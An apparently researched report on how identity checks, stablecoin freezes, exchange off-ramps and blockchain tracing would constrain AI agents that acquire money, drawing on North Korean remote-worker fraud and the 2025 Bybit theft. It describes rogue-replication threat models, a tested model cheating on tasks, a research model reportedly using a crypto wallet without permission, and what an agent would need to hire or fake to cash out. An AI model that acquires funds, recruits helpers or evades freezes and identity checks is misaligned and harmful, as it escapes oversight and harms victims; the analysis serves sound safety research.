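# Identity checks, asset freezes and cash-out limits on money acquired by AI agents

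## How digital tokens become usable resources, and who can stop them

Identity checks, asset freezes and cash-out limits restrict how holders of digital tokens can use them to buy things. Governments, banks and crypto companies set up these controls against human thieves, fraudsters and sanctioned states. The controls now also matter for AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions on a computer over many steps with little human direction. An agent that made money by trading or by exploiting a software flaw would probably hold it as tokens, since tokens do not require an account in a person's name. It would still have to exchange them for computing power, services or bank money, and several companies and public authorities can interfere with that exchange.

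### Wallets, tokens and the services around them

A blockchain is a ledger of payments, with identical copies kept on many computers. Separate operators run those computers and add new payments in batches, following the rules of their shared software. A payment is hard to undo once it is in the ledger, and anyone can read the whole history of a public blockchain. The ledger lists addresses, which are long strings of characters, instead of names. Tracing means following funds from address to address and linking the addresses to their owners.

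A self-custody wallet is an address whose tokens only the holder of a secret key can move. No company manages the wallet, so none checks the holder's identity. A program can hold a key just as a person can, which is why *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) treats such wallets as a necessary part of any AI system that pays its own costs. The paper adds that nobody can disable a wallet at the level of the blockchain's own rules. This is true of the wallet itself, but some of the tokens in it can still be frozen.

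Bitcoin and ether cannot be frozen because they have no issuer able to block them. A stablecoin is a token meant to hold the value of a currency, usually the dollar. The company that issues it promises to redeem it and often maintains its "smart contract", the small program on the blockchain that records who holds how much. Through that program the issuer can stop an address from moving the token, which is called freezing or blacklisting. Stablecoins were worth a total of 316 billion dollars in October 2025, according to the *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026) from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets the global standard against money laundering. About 95 percent of that was in coins that hold ordinary currency in reserve, nearly all of it dollars.

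An exchange is a company through which customers swap tokens for other tokens or for bank money. When it pays out bank money, it serves as an off-ramp, a service that turns tokens into bank money or cash. FATF's standards require countries to make exchanges establish who their customers are, a legal duty of financial firms called an identity check or KYC ("know your customer"). An over-the-counter broker swaps tokens for cash or a bank transfer privately, outside any exchange's order book.

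A bridge moves value from one blockchain to another, typically by locking tokens on the first and creating matching tokens on the second. A mixer pools funds from many people and pays them out again, which makes it hard to tell whose money went where.

### The route of one million dollars

Suppose a self-custody wallet holds one million dollars in a stablecoin. The holder might sell the tokens on an exchange and have the proceeds sent to a bank, sell them to a broker, or pay a server company directly in tokens. The parties involved differ considerably in what they know and what they can do about it.

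| Party | What it can see | What it can block | Where its power ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stablecoin issuer | Every transfer of its token on a public blockchain, by address; names only for its direct customers | Movement of its token from any address; redemption | Other tokens |
| Operators of a blockchain | Every transaction, by address | Any transaction, if enough operators agree | Names; other blockchains |
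| Exchange | The customer's identity documents, devices, internet addresses, deposits and withdrawals | Trading and withdrawals | Tokens that nobody has deposited with it |
| Bank | The account holder's name; the sender and size of each transfer | Transfers, or the whole account | Tokens, and usually their history before the exchange paid out |
| Server company | The account, the payment and some of the machine's activity | The account and the machine | The customer's remaining tokens |
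| Police | The public ledger, and records that firms must hand over | Assets at firms within legal reach; tokens whose key they have captured | Tokens under a key they do not have |
| Sanctions office | The public ledger, intelligence and firms' reports | Dealings with a listed party by anyone under its law | People and programs outside that law |

While the million dollars sits in the wallet, the issuer has the most direct power over it. But FATF explains that issuers usually check the identity only of "primary" customers, mostly exchanges and institutions that buy tokens from them or redeem tokens with them. Everyone else gets tokens from other holders. An issuer can therefore see a million dollars arrive at an address without knowing whose it is, so somebody has to give the issuer a reason to act. Often that is the police, who can ask an issuer to freeze a self-custody wallet they suspect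 of holding criminal money.

A freeze also works only on the issuer's own token. After Tether's stablecoin was frozen at addresses linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard in mid-2025, FATF warned that sanctioned Iranian entities might move to stablecoins that have no freeze function. Bridges also weaken the control, because the matching token on the second blockchain may have a different issuer. However, over-the-counter brokers typically demand stablecoins, according to the same report, so money held for weeks in unfreezable assets often returns to a freezable one just before it leaves the blockchain.

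The operators of a blockchain could in theory freeze all the tokens an address holds on that chain, whereas an issuer can freeze only its own. On the largest networks, thousands of independent operators would have to agree to ignore the address, and they have strong reasons not to start. Smaller networks with a few dozen operators can coordinate much faster, or halt the whole chain.

An exchange can link an address to a named customer. It cannot prevent a transfer from reaching its address, but it can decline to credit the customer, hold the funds or refuse a withdrawal. Many exchanges also cap daily withdrawals and raise the cap for customers who have verified more information about themselves, so a million dollars will not leave through a lightly checked account at once. A regulated exchange must screen customers against sanctions lists and follow the "Travel Rule", which requires it to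 collect and pass on details of the sender and recipient of a transfer.

Identity checks continue after an account is open. In a case that India's financial intelligence unit supplied to FATF, an Indian exchange noticed a group of customers who deposited Tether's stablecoin, sold it at once, withdrew rupees and did nothing else. Their internet addresses pointed to Southeast Asia, several of them used the same device, and their phones were off or out of reach. The exchange eventually reached 21 of them, who were working abroad, and the investigation led to a payment service that moved wages from scam centres in Cambodia and Myanmar. The exchange detected the problem without a victim's complaint, by comparing the customers' documents, devices and habits and finding inconsistencies.

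Exchanges vary widely in how well they do this, and in countries that have not adopted FATF's rules, some have no compliance programme at all. The same is true of brokers, many of whom are unlicensed. For anyone who wants to cash out, the off-ramp with the weakest checks that will handle the sum matters more than the average one.

After the exchange comes the bank, which sees a transfer to a named account holder and can ask where the money came from, hold the transfer, report it or close the account. An AI agent has no legal identity, so the account holder has to be a human, a company or a false identity. In *AI Replication*, the security researcher Rohlf (2024) supposed that an agent would keep its earnings in crypto because, although a bank might be more reliable, opening an account would be hard without identity theft.

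Police and sanctions offices act mostly through companies such as exchanges, banks and token issuers. Police obtain customer records from exchanges and banks, ask issuers to freeze tokens, and seize what the law allows. A sanctions office, such as the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control, issues a sanctions listing, an order that forbids people subject to its country's law to deal with a named person, firm or address. A listing takes effect through companies that would rather turn away a customer than face prosecution, since it does not itself move anything on a blockchain.

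An agent can rent a server much more directly if the server company accepts tokens, because its money then never passes through an exchange account or a bank account of its own. Qu and colleagues describe a growing number of services that sell computing and access to language models for crypto. *Where AI meets blockchain* (Wu, 2026), an analysis from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, likewise reports that people now use crypto tokens to buy and sell AI computing power. Outside AI, the monitoring team whose findings FATF cites assessed that North Korean entities had spent tokens without cashing out, using Tether's stablecoin in deals for military equipment and for copper, a raw material for munitions. FATF says that data on how common such purchases are remains limited, and it has asked countries to watch for growth.

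On this route, a million dollars could keep one copy of an agent running for a million hours, or about 114 years, or run about 114 copies for a year. This assumes a running cost of about one dollar an hour, a figure cited by Qu and colleagues that the Chinese developer MiniMax reported for its M2.5 model under certain configurations. A stronger model would cost far more. Even so, the sums taken in an ordinary crypto theft are large for an agent that only needs to keep running.

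### Why the question arises for AI agents

The idea that an AI system might earn its own money entered safety research as part of a threat model called autonomous replication and adaptation. METR (then called ARC Evals), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed the threat model in July 2023. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) recounts that an agent in this threat model makes money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime, spends it on more computing power, copies itself and adapts to obstacles.

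METR returned to the idea in November 2024 under the name "rogue replication", again with agents that earn money to pay for their own computing. In a later evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, METR defined the term as the ability of AI systems to acquire and maintain the resources they need to operate independently of humans, and to keep those resources from being shut down. The 2024 account describes a possible future as it looked then, and METR did not report that any agent had done this.

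METR's later assessments were at first reassuring. In its Codex-Max evaluation, it judged it very unlikely that agents would manage rogue replication within the next six months. This was partly based on the model's "time horizon", meaning how long a task takes a human expert when the model succeeds at it half the time. METR put the model's horizon at about 2 hours 40 minutes and projected a worst case of roughly 13 hours by April 2026. It considered anything below 20 hours too little for the threats it had in mind. METR also noted that an agent would have to avoid detection by police and fraud-prevention teams, and that agents did worse in messy real settings than on tests.

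The period covered by that forecast has ended, and the measure behind it has become hard to interpret. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated its time horizon at about 11 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 40 hours. The model had cheated on many tasks, and counting those attempts as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours. METR regards none of these numbers as robust. They no longer show whether such a model is above or below the 20-hour line, and METR drew no conclusion about rogue replication from them.

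METR's *Progress Report* (2026) covers a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it robust against a determined effort to shut it down. This finding has little direct bearing on money, because an agent on its developer's own machines has no computing bill to pay. However, the agents were weak at strategic judgement, stealth and modelling an adversary, which are skills they would need to deceive a fraud team. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of AI dangers, had already named identity verification as one of the few areas in which models still fell short of autonomous replication. METR also knew of no case, outside artificial scenarios, in which an agent took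 egregious action to gain long-term power. However, *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reported that an OpenAI research model used a crypto wallet without permission in June 2026 to pay test-network fees.

The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) argues that a wallet doesn't make an agent autonomous, because the agent is no more intelligent than before and no harder to shut down, since administrators can still switch off its servers. An agent acting on its own initiative would also have to copy or recreate its model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) notes that the most capable models may then need specialised hardware to run. METR's original framework allowed for an agent that instead keeps using a developer's model over the internet, but the developer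 can close the account that such an agent depends on.

Qu and colleagues accept much of this. In their scheme an agent becomes self-funding when its expected revenue over some period, E[R], at least covers its operating cost:

E[R] ≥ C_inference + C_tools + C_cloud + C_transactions + C_retries

The terms on the right are the costs of running the model, outside tools, servers, blockchain fees and failed attempts. An agent that meets this condition can still lose everything when a hosting company closes its account, however much money it has. To survive that, it must start new copies faster than others take them down (λ_spawn > λ_takedown). Money pays for the new copies, so a freeze slows their creation, while a server company that finds and closes accounts speeds up the takedowns. Because both controls affect the same inequality, neither has to be perfect if the other is strong.

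### Money with a victim and money without one

How many of these controls come into play depends on where the money came from. An exploiter takes funds by abusing a flaw in a system or stealing its keys. The victim normally notices, and on a public blockchain can see within minutes how much was taken, when, and which address received it. Once the victim publishes that address, issuers have grounds for a freeze, exchanges can watch for deposits of the stolen funds, and police have a crime to investigate.

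Trading profits raise no such alarm. The person on the other side of the trade agreed to the price and has nothing to report. The address carries no label, the issuer has no lawful reason to freeze it, and tracing leads back to ordinary trades. The remaining controls are the identity check, which applies to every customer whatever the source of the money, and the monitoring that exchanges build on it. The Indian case shows that such monitoring can catch people nobody has complained about, but it works only where there is a customer file. An agent that paid its trading profits straight to a server company would meet no identity check unless the server company ran one.

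It is not always clear whether money was stolen. A trader who manipulates the price in a thin market has victims, but they may take time to understand what happened and may disagree with the trader about whether it was theft.

A successful exploit brings in a lump sum, whereas trading or paid work brings in money over time. An agent with a large enough reserve from an exploit can operate for years without ever meeting the break-even condition, but a single timely freeze could block its access to most of that reserve. No single freeze would end the income from trading or paid work, though the agent has to keep earning it.

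So far, the size of criminal income is better documented than honest earnings by agents. Rohlf put the average ransomware payment in 2024 at about 5 million dollars, far above what he expected from legitimate online work. Research from IC3, an academic initiative on cryptocurrencies, covered more than 1,900 projects. The Defiant's *IC3 Paper Finds Most AI Agent Platforms Show No Evidence* reports that most AI-agent crypto platforms showed no clear evidence that their agents traded autonomously, and holders of the projects' tokens lost a combined 191.7 million dollars.

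Paid work has no victim either. Qu and colleagues report that leading agents scored 2.5 percent in 2025 on the Remote Labor Index, a test that uses real freelance projects. Those agents did well on narrower tasks such as writing code, but often failed to deliver complete, professional-quality work in fields such as 3D modelling and architectural design. The score applies only to 2025 agents and does not measure profit, which also depends on what an agent spends to finish a job. An agent that did earn money this way would, like an honest trader, face little risk from a freeze, and its main obstacle would be the identity check.

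Rohlf, who thinks autonomous replication very unlikely in the short to medium term, also saw a difference between human thieves and agents. Cybercrime attracts police and security researchers, and a human thief risks arrest. He doubted that this risk would deter an agent: "There is no cost you can extract from a large vector of numbers." If he is right, controls on the money itself, or on the machines it pays for, would have to replace the fear of prison as a restraint.

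## Identity checks: North Korean remote workers hired and paid under false names

Even an AI agent that made its money through honest trading would face an identity check at a bank or exchange. North Korea has tested such checks for years by placing computer programmers in foreign companies under false names. The programmers have to convince an employer of their identity, and then a bank or payment company, which is legally required to know who its customers are.

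### What the law requires

In the United States, a bank must collect a new customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number, and verify them against documents, databases or both. When a company first opens an account, the bank must also identify its "beneficial owners", meaning anyone with a stake of 25 percent or more, plus one person who controls the company. The bank must then keep comparing the customer's transactions with what it would expect and report suspicious ones to the Treasury, generally once they reach 5,000 dollars. A crypto exchange usually counts as a "money services business", which must also verify its customers and must report suspicious transactions starting at 2,000 dollars, but the beneficial-owner rule does not apply to it.

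In the European Union, national laws based on a common directive impose much the same duties, and firms must report suspicions regardless of the amount involved. A single regulation will apply directly in all member states from July 2027.

The travel rule, which requires firms to send customer details with a crypto transfer, starts at 3,000 dollars in the United States. The EU's version has applied to transfers of any size since the end of 2024. When a customer moves more than 1,000 euros to or from their own self-custody wallet, the exchange must also check that the customer controls it. The rule does not cover transfers between two self-custody wallets.

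In its yearly survey of how countries apply these standards, FATF (2026) found that 91 of 109 countries (83 percent) had passed a travel-rule law, up from 73 percent in 2025. But 55 of the 91 had not yet taken any action against a firm under it, and FATF did not verify the governments' answers. Its formal assessments found much worse results, with only 43 of the 149 countries assessed by April 2026 meeting or mostly meeting the requirement on preventive measures, which include customer checks and the travel rule. Some assessments may miss recent laws, so the real position is probably between the two figures. FATF also describes offshore exchanges that recruit customers in countries where they hold no licence, and in some cases advise them to supply false information.

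### The workers and what they earned

*The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025) is the most detailed public account of the programmers. It comes from the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), a group of eleven governments, including those of the United States, Japan and South Korea, that watches for breaches of UN sanctions on North Korea. The group estimated that in early 2025, 1,000 to 1,500 of the programmers were in China and 150 to 300 were in Russia. Others worked from at least six more countries or from North Korea itself. UN resolutions forbid all of them to earn income abroad.

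One team of at least eight North Koreans did freelance programming for an American software company for eight years, until November 2024. They were based in an apartment complex in Laos for part of that time. One member used a Ukrainian identity to work for a European manufacturer from August 2022 to July 2023 and probably earned more than €200,000. Another became a senior leader at an American start-up and commissioned up to $250,000 of work on its behalf, some of it from fellow North Koreans. A man from a different team held jobs at three or more US companies in June 2024. He also appeared to have been a lead engineer at a Singaporean company that issued verifiable digital certificates.

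Estimates of the total income are much less reliable. *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses*, a March 2026 Treasury Department release, gives the figure US officials use, nearly 800 million dollars for 2024. *Responding to the Evolution and Global Expansion*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives a range of 350 to 800 million dollars a year.

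The higher estimate is hard to reconcile with the known number of workers. According to MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), programmers in Russia and China may earn up to 10,000 dollars a month. If all 1,150 to 1,800 of them earned that much all year, they would make 138 to 216 million dollars. Either the rest comes from workers elsewhere or from exceptional earners, or the estimate is too high. MSMT also put the state's 2025 income from all its labourers abroad, most of whom are not programmers, at 450 to 800 million dollars.

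Court cases are a better guide to what a false identity can earn. The table draws on four, three of which ended in convictions. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* (April 2026) describes one of these, and its similarly titled *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes* (May 2026) describes the other two. The fourth is an indictment, reported in *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme* (Otto, 2026). The averages and percentages come from dividing the published figures, many of which are minimums.

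| Scheme | Period | Employers | Revenue | Average per employer | Known pay of US helpers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kejia Wang, Zhenxing Wang and four others | 2021 to October 2024 | Over 100 | Over $5 million | About $50,000 | Nearly $700,000 (14%) |
| Erick Prince and others | June 2020 to August 2024 | Over 64 | Over $943,000 | About $15,000 | $89,000 to Prince alone (9%) |
| Matthew Knoot | July 2022 to August 2023 | At least 4 | Over $250,000 | About $62,000 | $15,100 (6%) |
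| Ohio indictment (alleged) | 2019 to 2025 | Over 70 | About $3 million | About $43,000 | No total published |

An average of 15,000 dollars implies that many of the jobs in the Prince case were short or badly paid. That sum would still keep one copy of an agent running for around 20 months, at the cost of about one dollar an hour cited earlier.

### Documents, faces and paid helpers

Many of the workers register on job platforms with forged identity documents or images of genuine ones lent by other people, according to the FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), which several governments issued together in July. Others buy stolen identities. The Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme* describes how Oleksandr Didenko of Kyiv sold the identities of US citizens to North Koreans, who used them to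 get work at 40 American companies. The Wang scheme used the identities of more than 80 people.

Evidence about AI-altered faces is thinner. The July alert warns that the workers use AI to hide who they are and that language models can help them write a convincing profile in a foreign language. It tells employers to look out for video that seems manipulated or generated. FATF reports that criminals used deepfake video interviews in recruitment scams and stole more than a million dollars in crypto. Those deepfakes had to win the trust of victims, who then installed malware or gave access to a wallet, but did not have to pass a bank's identity check.

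Neither FATF nor the governments behind the alert estimate how often a remote check accepts a synthetic face or a forged document. The court cases don't show this either, because prosecutors count the identities that worked, not the applications that employers or platforms turned away. Eighty successful identities could mean that nearly every attempt succeeded, or that one in fifty did. On this question, the cases establish only that some false identities get through.

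In January 2025 the FBI (2025) advised employers to carry out as much of the hiring process as possible in person, and that July it suggested in-person drug tests or fingerprinting. By October 2026, Otto reports, the workers were paying US citizens to appear in interviews and take drug tests for them, a change the FBI attributed to better detection. This is indirect evidence that generated faces did not reliably get through, since otherwise the workers would have had less reason to pay people to appear on camera. A drug test requires a real person, but the workers could hire one, so the in-person check made the fraud more expensive without ending it.

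Most of the helpers had the more routine job of hosting laptops. An American employer normally sends a new remote worker a laptop and expects it to connect from an American address. Helpers received these laptops and kept them running at home, in what investigators call a "laptop farm", while the worker used them from abroad. In the Wang scheme, at least five people in the United States together hosted hundreds of computers. In the Ohio case, prosecutors allege that one man, whom they have not charged, kept about two dozen company laptops online and moved more than 320,000 dollars through accounts opened under false names. Another man allegedly let a worker use his name and a fraudulent driver's licence to get a job.

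Helpers also dealt with the banks. Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, both US nationals, created shell companies that had financial accounts but no staff or business of their own. Employers paid millions of dollars into those accounts, and much of the money then went abroad. A bank that looked for the owners of these companies would have found real people living in New Jersey. The beneficial-owner rule helps a bank identify who owns a company, but the bank cannot easily use it to tell whether the owner is acting for somebody else. Banks had to detect that through monitoring, and the scheme ran for about three years before the searches of October 2024.

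Amnokgang is a North Korean company that manages programmers in Russia. According to MSMT, it collected their earnings through accounts at an online payment company, which repeatedly blocked payments and suspended accounts. In mid-2024 a collaborator in Vietnam opened a bank account for it in the United States, with an Argentine as the named beneficiary. The bank did not know about the earlier blocks and suspensions.

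Much of the workers' earnings ended up as crypto. In March 2026 the Treasury Department sanctioned a Vietnamese businessman who had converted about 2.5 million dollars into crypto for North Koreans, including money earned by Amnokgang's programmers. *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings* (Greig, 2026) reports that in October the Treasury also accused two Russians of handling about 3.5 million dollars each in crypto for the company, one since 2024 and the other since January 2025.

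### How investigators found them

Police mostly caught the helpers, by finding the laptops. Knoot's part in his scheme ended when the FBI searched his Nashville home in August 2023. In October 2024 agents searched eight places in three states for the Wang case and recovered more than 70 laptops and remote-access devices. In June 2025 the Justice Department announced searches of 29 known or suspected laptop farms in 16 states. In September 2026 agents went to more than 40 homes in Texas and took 187 laptops and other devices, according to *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026).

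It is unclear from the Justice Department's accounts of the Wang, Knoot and Prince cases whether a bank's report or a failed identity check helped lead investigators to the houses. Some workers were found out or fired for other reasons. A badly configured North Korean server let analysts at 38 North, a publication that studies the country, examine the work of a group of animators who had posed as non-Koreans. One programmer from the team in Laos lost a job at an American crypto company soon after starting in October 2021 because he missed his project's milestones, but he found similar work at another company the following August.

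Most of the money was gone by the time police arrived. The 29 financial accounts that investigators seized in June 2025 held only tens of thousands of dollars. In the Wang case, the judge ordered the two men to forfeit $600,000 of the helpers' pay. By April 2026 the government had received $400,000 of it, about 8 percent of what the scheme earned for North Korea. Didenko agreed to forfeit more than $1.4 million.

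American courts can punish helpers within their reach. Kejia Wang received 108 months in prison, Zhenxing Wang 92, Didenko 60, and Knoot and Prince 18 each. Eight other people indicted in the Wang case were still at large in April 2026. MSMT says its members gave China details of several teams working there and that China did not indicate it had acted. Some other countries did respond. Argentina opened an investigation into a woman who allegedly helped launder the workers' pay and froze some assets (Greig, 2026, *Nations take action on North Korean IT workers after UN report*). Pakistan brought a case against an alleged forger.

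CrowdStrike, a security company that helped with the Texas operation, expects shutting down a laptop farm to have only a limited, mostly local effect. The FBI says that no single warning sign identifies these workers, because many of their habits look like ordinary remote work. It also says that blunt filters would reject qualified applicants too, and recommends several layers of checks that continue after hiring.

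### What an AI agent would have to hire or fake

An AI agent would share one of the workers' main problems, because it could not appear in person in the target country either. The North Koreans were in Laos or China, so they paid Americans to receive parcels, attend interviews and open accounts. Some also hired freelancers in Pakistan, India and Nigeria to do the programming, so the person on the payroll, the person at the interview and the person doing the work could all be different people. An AI agent with money might hire people to play the parts of a false employee in the same way.

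An AI agent would need more help than the workers did. A North Korean programmer can talk to an employer on video, answer an unexpected question in person, or travel to another country with a passport. An agent would need a generated face or a hired person for each live check. It might also find recruiting harder. Kejia Wang travelled to China twice in 2023 to discuss the scheme with the people behind it, including a former classmate he knew to be North Korean. An agent has no such personal ties, but it could approach strangers online. The FBI says the workers already look for people under financial strain. A helper who controls a bank account can also keep whatever arrives in it, and none of these cases shows whether a program could prevent that.

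The risk of arrest can deter the helpers an agent would depend on, which also weakens Rohlf's argument that this risk would not deter an agent. By May 2026 the Justice Department had secured eight sentences in five months against people who ran laptop farms in the United States. If such sentences make helpers scarcer or more expensive, they limit an agent too. So far they have not stopped the North Koreans from finding new helpers.

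The comparison is weaker for an agent that already holds tokens, because it would need an exchange account rather than a job, and passing an employer's hiring process is little evidence that it could pass a KYC check. The Wangs' shell companies are a closer parallel, because real people opened the accounts and passed the money on. In the three schemes that led to convictions, helpers received between 6 and 14 percent of the revenue. At those rates, cashing out the million dollars in the earlier example would cost between 60,000 and 140,000 dollars.

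That is only a rough guide, since the fees also paid for hosting laptops and the money arrived as wages from established companies. A million dollars in crypto reaching a new customer's account all at once would look much stranger to an exchange. The Wang scheme brought in 5 million dollars over roughly three to four years with six American helpers. At that rate, a million would have taken about seven to nine months.

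## Tracing and brokers: the Bybit theft of February 2025

North Korea's hackers steal tokens directly, so they don't need false names to get money as its programmers do, but every transfer they make stays on a public ledger. In February 2025 they took about 1.5 billion dollars from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai, in what was then the largest crypto theft on record. Lawfare's *The World's Underground Bankers* puts the sum at roughly 5 percent of North Korea's annual economic output. Investigators identified the thieves within days and traced much of the money as it moved, but a year and a half later Bybit had recovered or frozen only about a twentieth of the stolen money.

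### Linking addresses to an owner

A bitcoin wallet keeps each amount it receives as a separate unit, which the holder can only spend whole, rather like a banknote. In an example from *Tendrils of Crime* (Ahmed-Rengers, Shumailov and Anderson, 2019), Bob owes Alice 0.5 bitcoin but holds a single unit of 50. His wallet sends 0.5 to Alice and returns the other 49.5 to Bob as change, usually at a new address. One person can build up hundreds of addresses this way without trying to hide anything, so investigators have to work out which addresses belong to the same person, a process called clustering.

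When a transaction spends units from several addresses, each unit needs a signature from its own key. Under the most studied clustering rule, analysts assume that one person holds all those keys. *Safeguarding the Evidential Value of Forensic Cryptocurrency Investigations* (2019) rates this as the safest and most effective rule in use. With other rules, analysts try to identify the change, which goes back to the payer, but they have to guess because the ledger does not mark it. According to *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin* (2021), they have lacked verified data to check those guesses against. One 2015 test of clustering was possible only because a flaw in a wallet program revealed which addresses belonged to 37,585 wallets.

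The signature rule wrongly treats several people as a single owner when they sign one transaction together, as the users of some mixers do. Such false links probably explain the "superclusters" found in *Heuristic-Based Address Clustering in Cardano Blockchain* (2025), a study of another blockchain. A missed link hides part of what a suspect owns. Because prosecutors use clusters as evidence, these mistakes can lead to missed or even false convictions.

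Tracing companies sell labels that match clusters to known exchanges, mixers and markets, and both police and exchanges rely on these labels. *Ghost Clusters* (Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2025) checked the labels of Chainalysis, the largest of these companies, against records police had seized from three criminal services. Depending on the comparison, the labels captured between 24.54 and 94.85 percent of what the records showed, and fewer than 0.5 percent were false positives.

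An exchange that screens deposits against such labels will therefore rarely link a deposit to the wrong service, but it may miss most of an illicit service's addresses. The coverage also changed over time, and when Lubbertsen and colleagues added a second tracing company, they found it hard to generalise from their results. Their sample was also small, with only three services.

### How much of a mixed balance counts as stolen

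Stolen coins often end up at an address that also holds legitimate ones. Suppose three stolen bitcoin arrive at an address, then seven clean ones, and the holder sends five to an exchange. The ledger records these amounts, but they don't determine how many of the five are stolen.

Under the "haircut" rule, every payment carries the same share of stolen money as the balance it came from:

stolen part of the payment = 5 × 3 / (3 + 7) = 1.5 bitcoin

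Under the "first in, first out" rule, coins leave in the order they arrived. The three stolen coins arrived first, so the payment includes all three, and the exchange holds twice as much stolen money as under the haircut rule. The harsher "poison" rule treats everything that leaves a partly stolen balance as stolen.

| Rule | Stolen part of the 5 sent | Stolen part of the 5 kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
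| Haircut | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| First in, first out | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| First in, first out, if the clean coins had arrived first | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Poison | 5 | 5 | 10 |

If three stolen coins are mixed with seven clean ones, the poison rule treats all ten as stolen. The haircut rule keeps the stolen total at three but spreads it among more holders as the coins move. When Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues applied the two rules to a couple of large thefts from 2014, they found that more than 90 percent of active wallets contained some stolen money by 2017. Freezing every such wallet would affect almost everyone who used bitcoin. *Probing the Mystery of Cryptocurrency Theft* (2019) also found poison impractical for regulators and investigators, and haircut poorly suited to tracking because it marks so many transactions.

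Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues prefer first in, first out, which comes from Clayton's case, a London judgment of 1816 that courts in Britain and many Commonwealth countries still follow. The rule keeps the stolen coins together and lets an investigator trace any coin backwards as well as forwards. Its weakness is that the order in which coins reached the address alone decides whether the exchange in the table holds three stolen coins or none.

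None of these rules handles swaps well. When a thief swaps stolen ether for someone else's bitcoin, the other party receives the stolen ether and the thief receives bitcoin that was never stolen. Investigators have to follow the bitcoin to find the thief, but an exchange that checks only whether a deposit came from a listed theft may stop the other party instead.

### The stolen ether

The security company Hacken explains that the thieves tampered with the web interface that authorised signers used to approve Bybit's transfers. On 21 February the signers approved a transaction whose underlying instruction gave the thieves control of a wallet. Researchers reported identifying the first addresses involved within 18 minutes, but nobody could freeze the stolen ether because ether has no issuer.

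*The Bybit Hack*, by TRM Labs, which sells tracing tools, estimates that at least 160 million dollars passed through laundering channels within 48 hours. By 26 February the figure was above 400 million, more than a quarter of the total stolen. TRM says that North Korean hackers had often relied on mixers, but that this sum was too large for mixers, so the thieves moved the money quickly, in a very large number of transactions, to overwhelm the people tracing it.

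On 26 February the FBI publicly attributed the theft to North Korea in a notice, *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025), which lists 51 Ethereum addresses that held or had held the stolen money. By then, according to the notice, the thieves had spread some of it over thousands of addresses on several blockchains. The FBI asked exchanges, bridges, tracing companies and others to block transactions "with or derived from" the thieves' addresses. Read literally, that wording is the poison rule, with no limit on how far down the chain it should apply. The FBI was making a request, so each company could decide how much to block.

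Within eleven days of the theft, the thieves had converted 417,348 ether, or 83 percent of the total, into bitcoin held in 6,954 wallets. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, published these figures on 4 March, and the crypto news site ForkLog reported them. The converted ether was worth about a billion dollars, or roughly 90 million dollars a day. Bitcoin is no harder to freeze than ether, but the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* suggests that North Korean thieves prefer it because its many separate units make it harder to trace.

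Zhou published a second count on 21 April, which ForkLog also reported. "Gone dark" means investigators could no longer trace the money, mostly after it went through mixers. Each dollar amount in the table is his percentage multiplied by his total of $1.4 billion.

| Date | Still traceable | Gone dark | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March 2025 | 77% (about $1,080 million) | 20% (about $280 million) | 3% (about $42 million) |
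| 21 April 2025 | 68.57% (about $960 million) | 27.59% (about $386 million) | 3.84% (about $54 million) |

In those seven weeks, investigators lost track of roughly another 106 million dollars, while the frozen amount grew by only about 12 million. The 12 million is approximate because the March figures are rounded. Bybit had offered a reward of 10 percent of any funds that people helped to freeze or recover.

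Accounts from later in 2025 instead report how much of the money had been laundered. The Defiant's *North Korean Hackers Have Laundered Over $1 Billion Stolen From Bybit* reported that over 80 percent had gone to Chinese money launderers and decentralised platforms in under six months. Crowdfund Insider's *North Korea's Crypto Theft Machine Shows No Signs of Slowing* cites the tracing company Elliptic for a similar figure, more than a billion dollars in the first six months. Laundered money can still be traceable, but investigators sometimes follow a coin all the way to a broker and are still unable to get it back.

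The latest figures are from August 2026, when Bybit (2026) said it had recovered about 48.4 million dollars and that about 30.5 million more was frozen at more than 28 exchanges and custodians. If the two sums do not overlap, they total 79 million dollars, or about 5 percent of the 1.5 billion stolen. In April 2025, Zhou had counted about a billion dollars as either traceable or frozen. Token prices have moved since, so the comparison is inexact, but investigators recovered very little of the money they could trace.

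Tracing shows where money is, but it leads to recovery only if the money reaches someone able and willing to block it. Hacken describes one case in which about $150,000 of the Bybit money reached an exchange and was frozen and seized. The other billion dollars or more did not stay anywhere like that long enough for someone to block it.

Bybit has since tried to require more people to block the money. It sued North Korea in a US federal court and won a preliminary injunction that forbids unnamed holders of identified stolen assets from moving them. Such an order can bind an exchange within the court's jurisdiction, but a broker in another country who controls the key to an address can ignore it.

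### Brokers who pay cash

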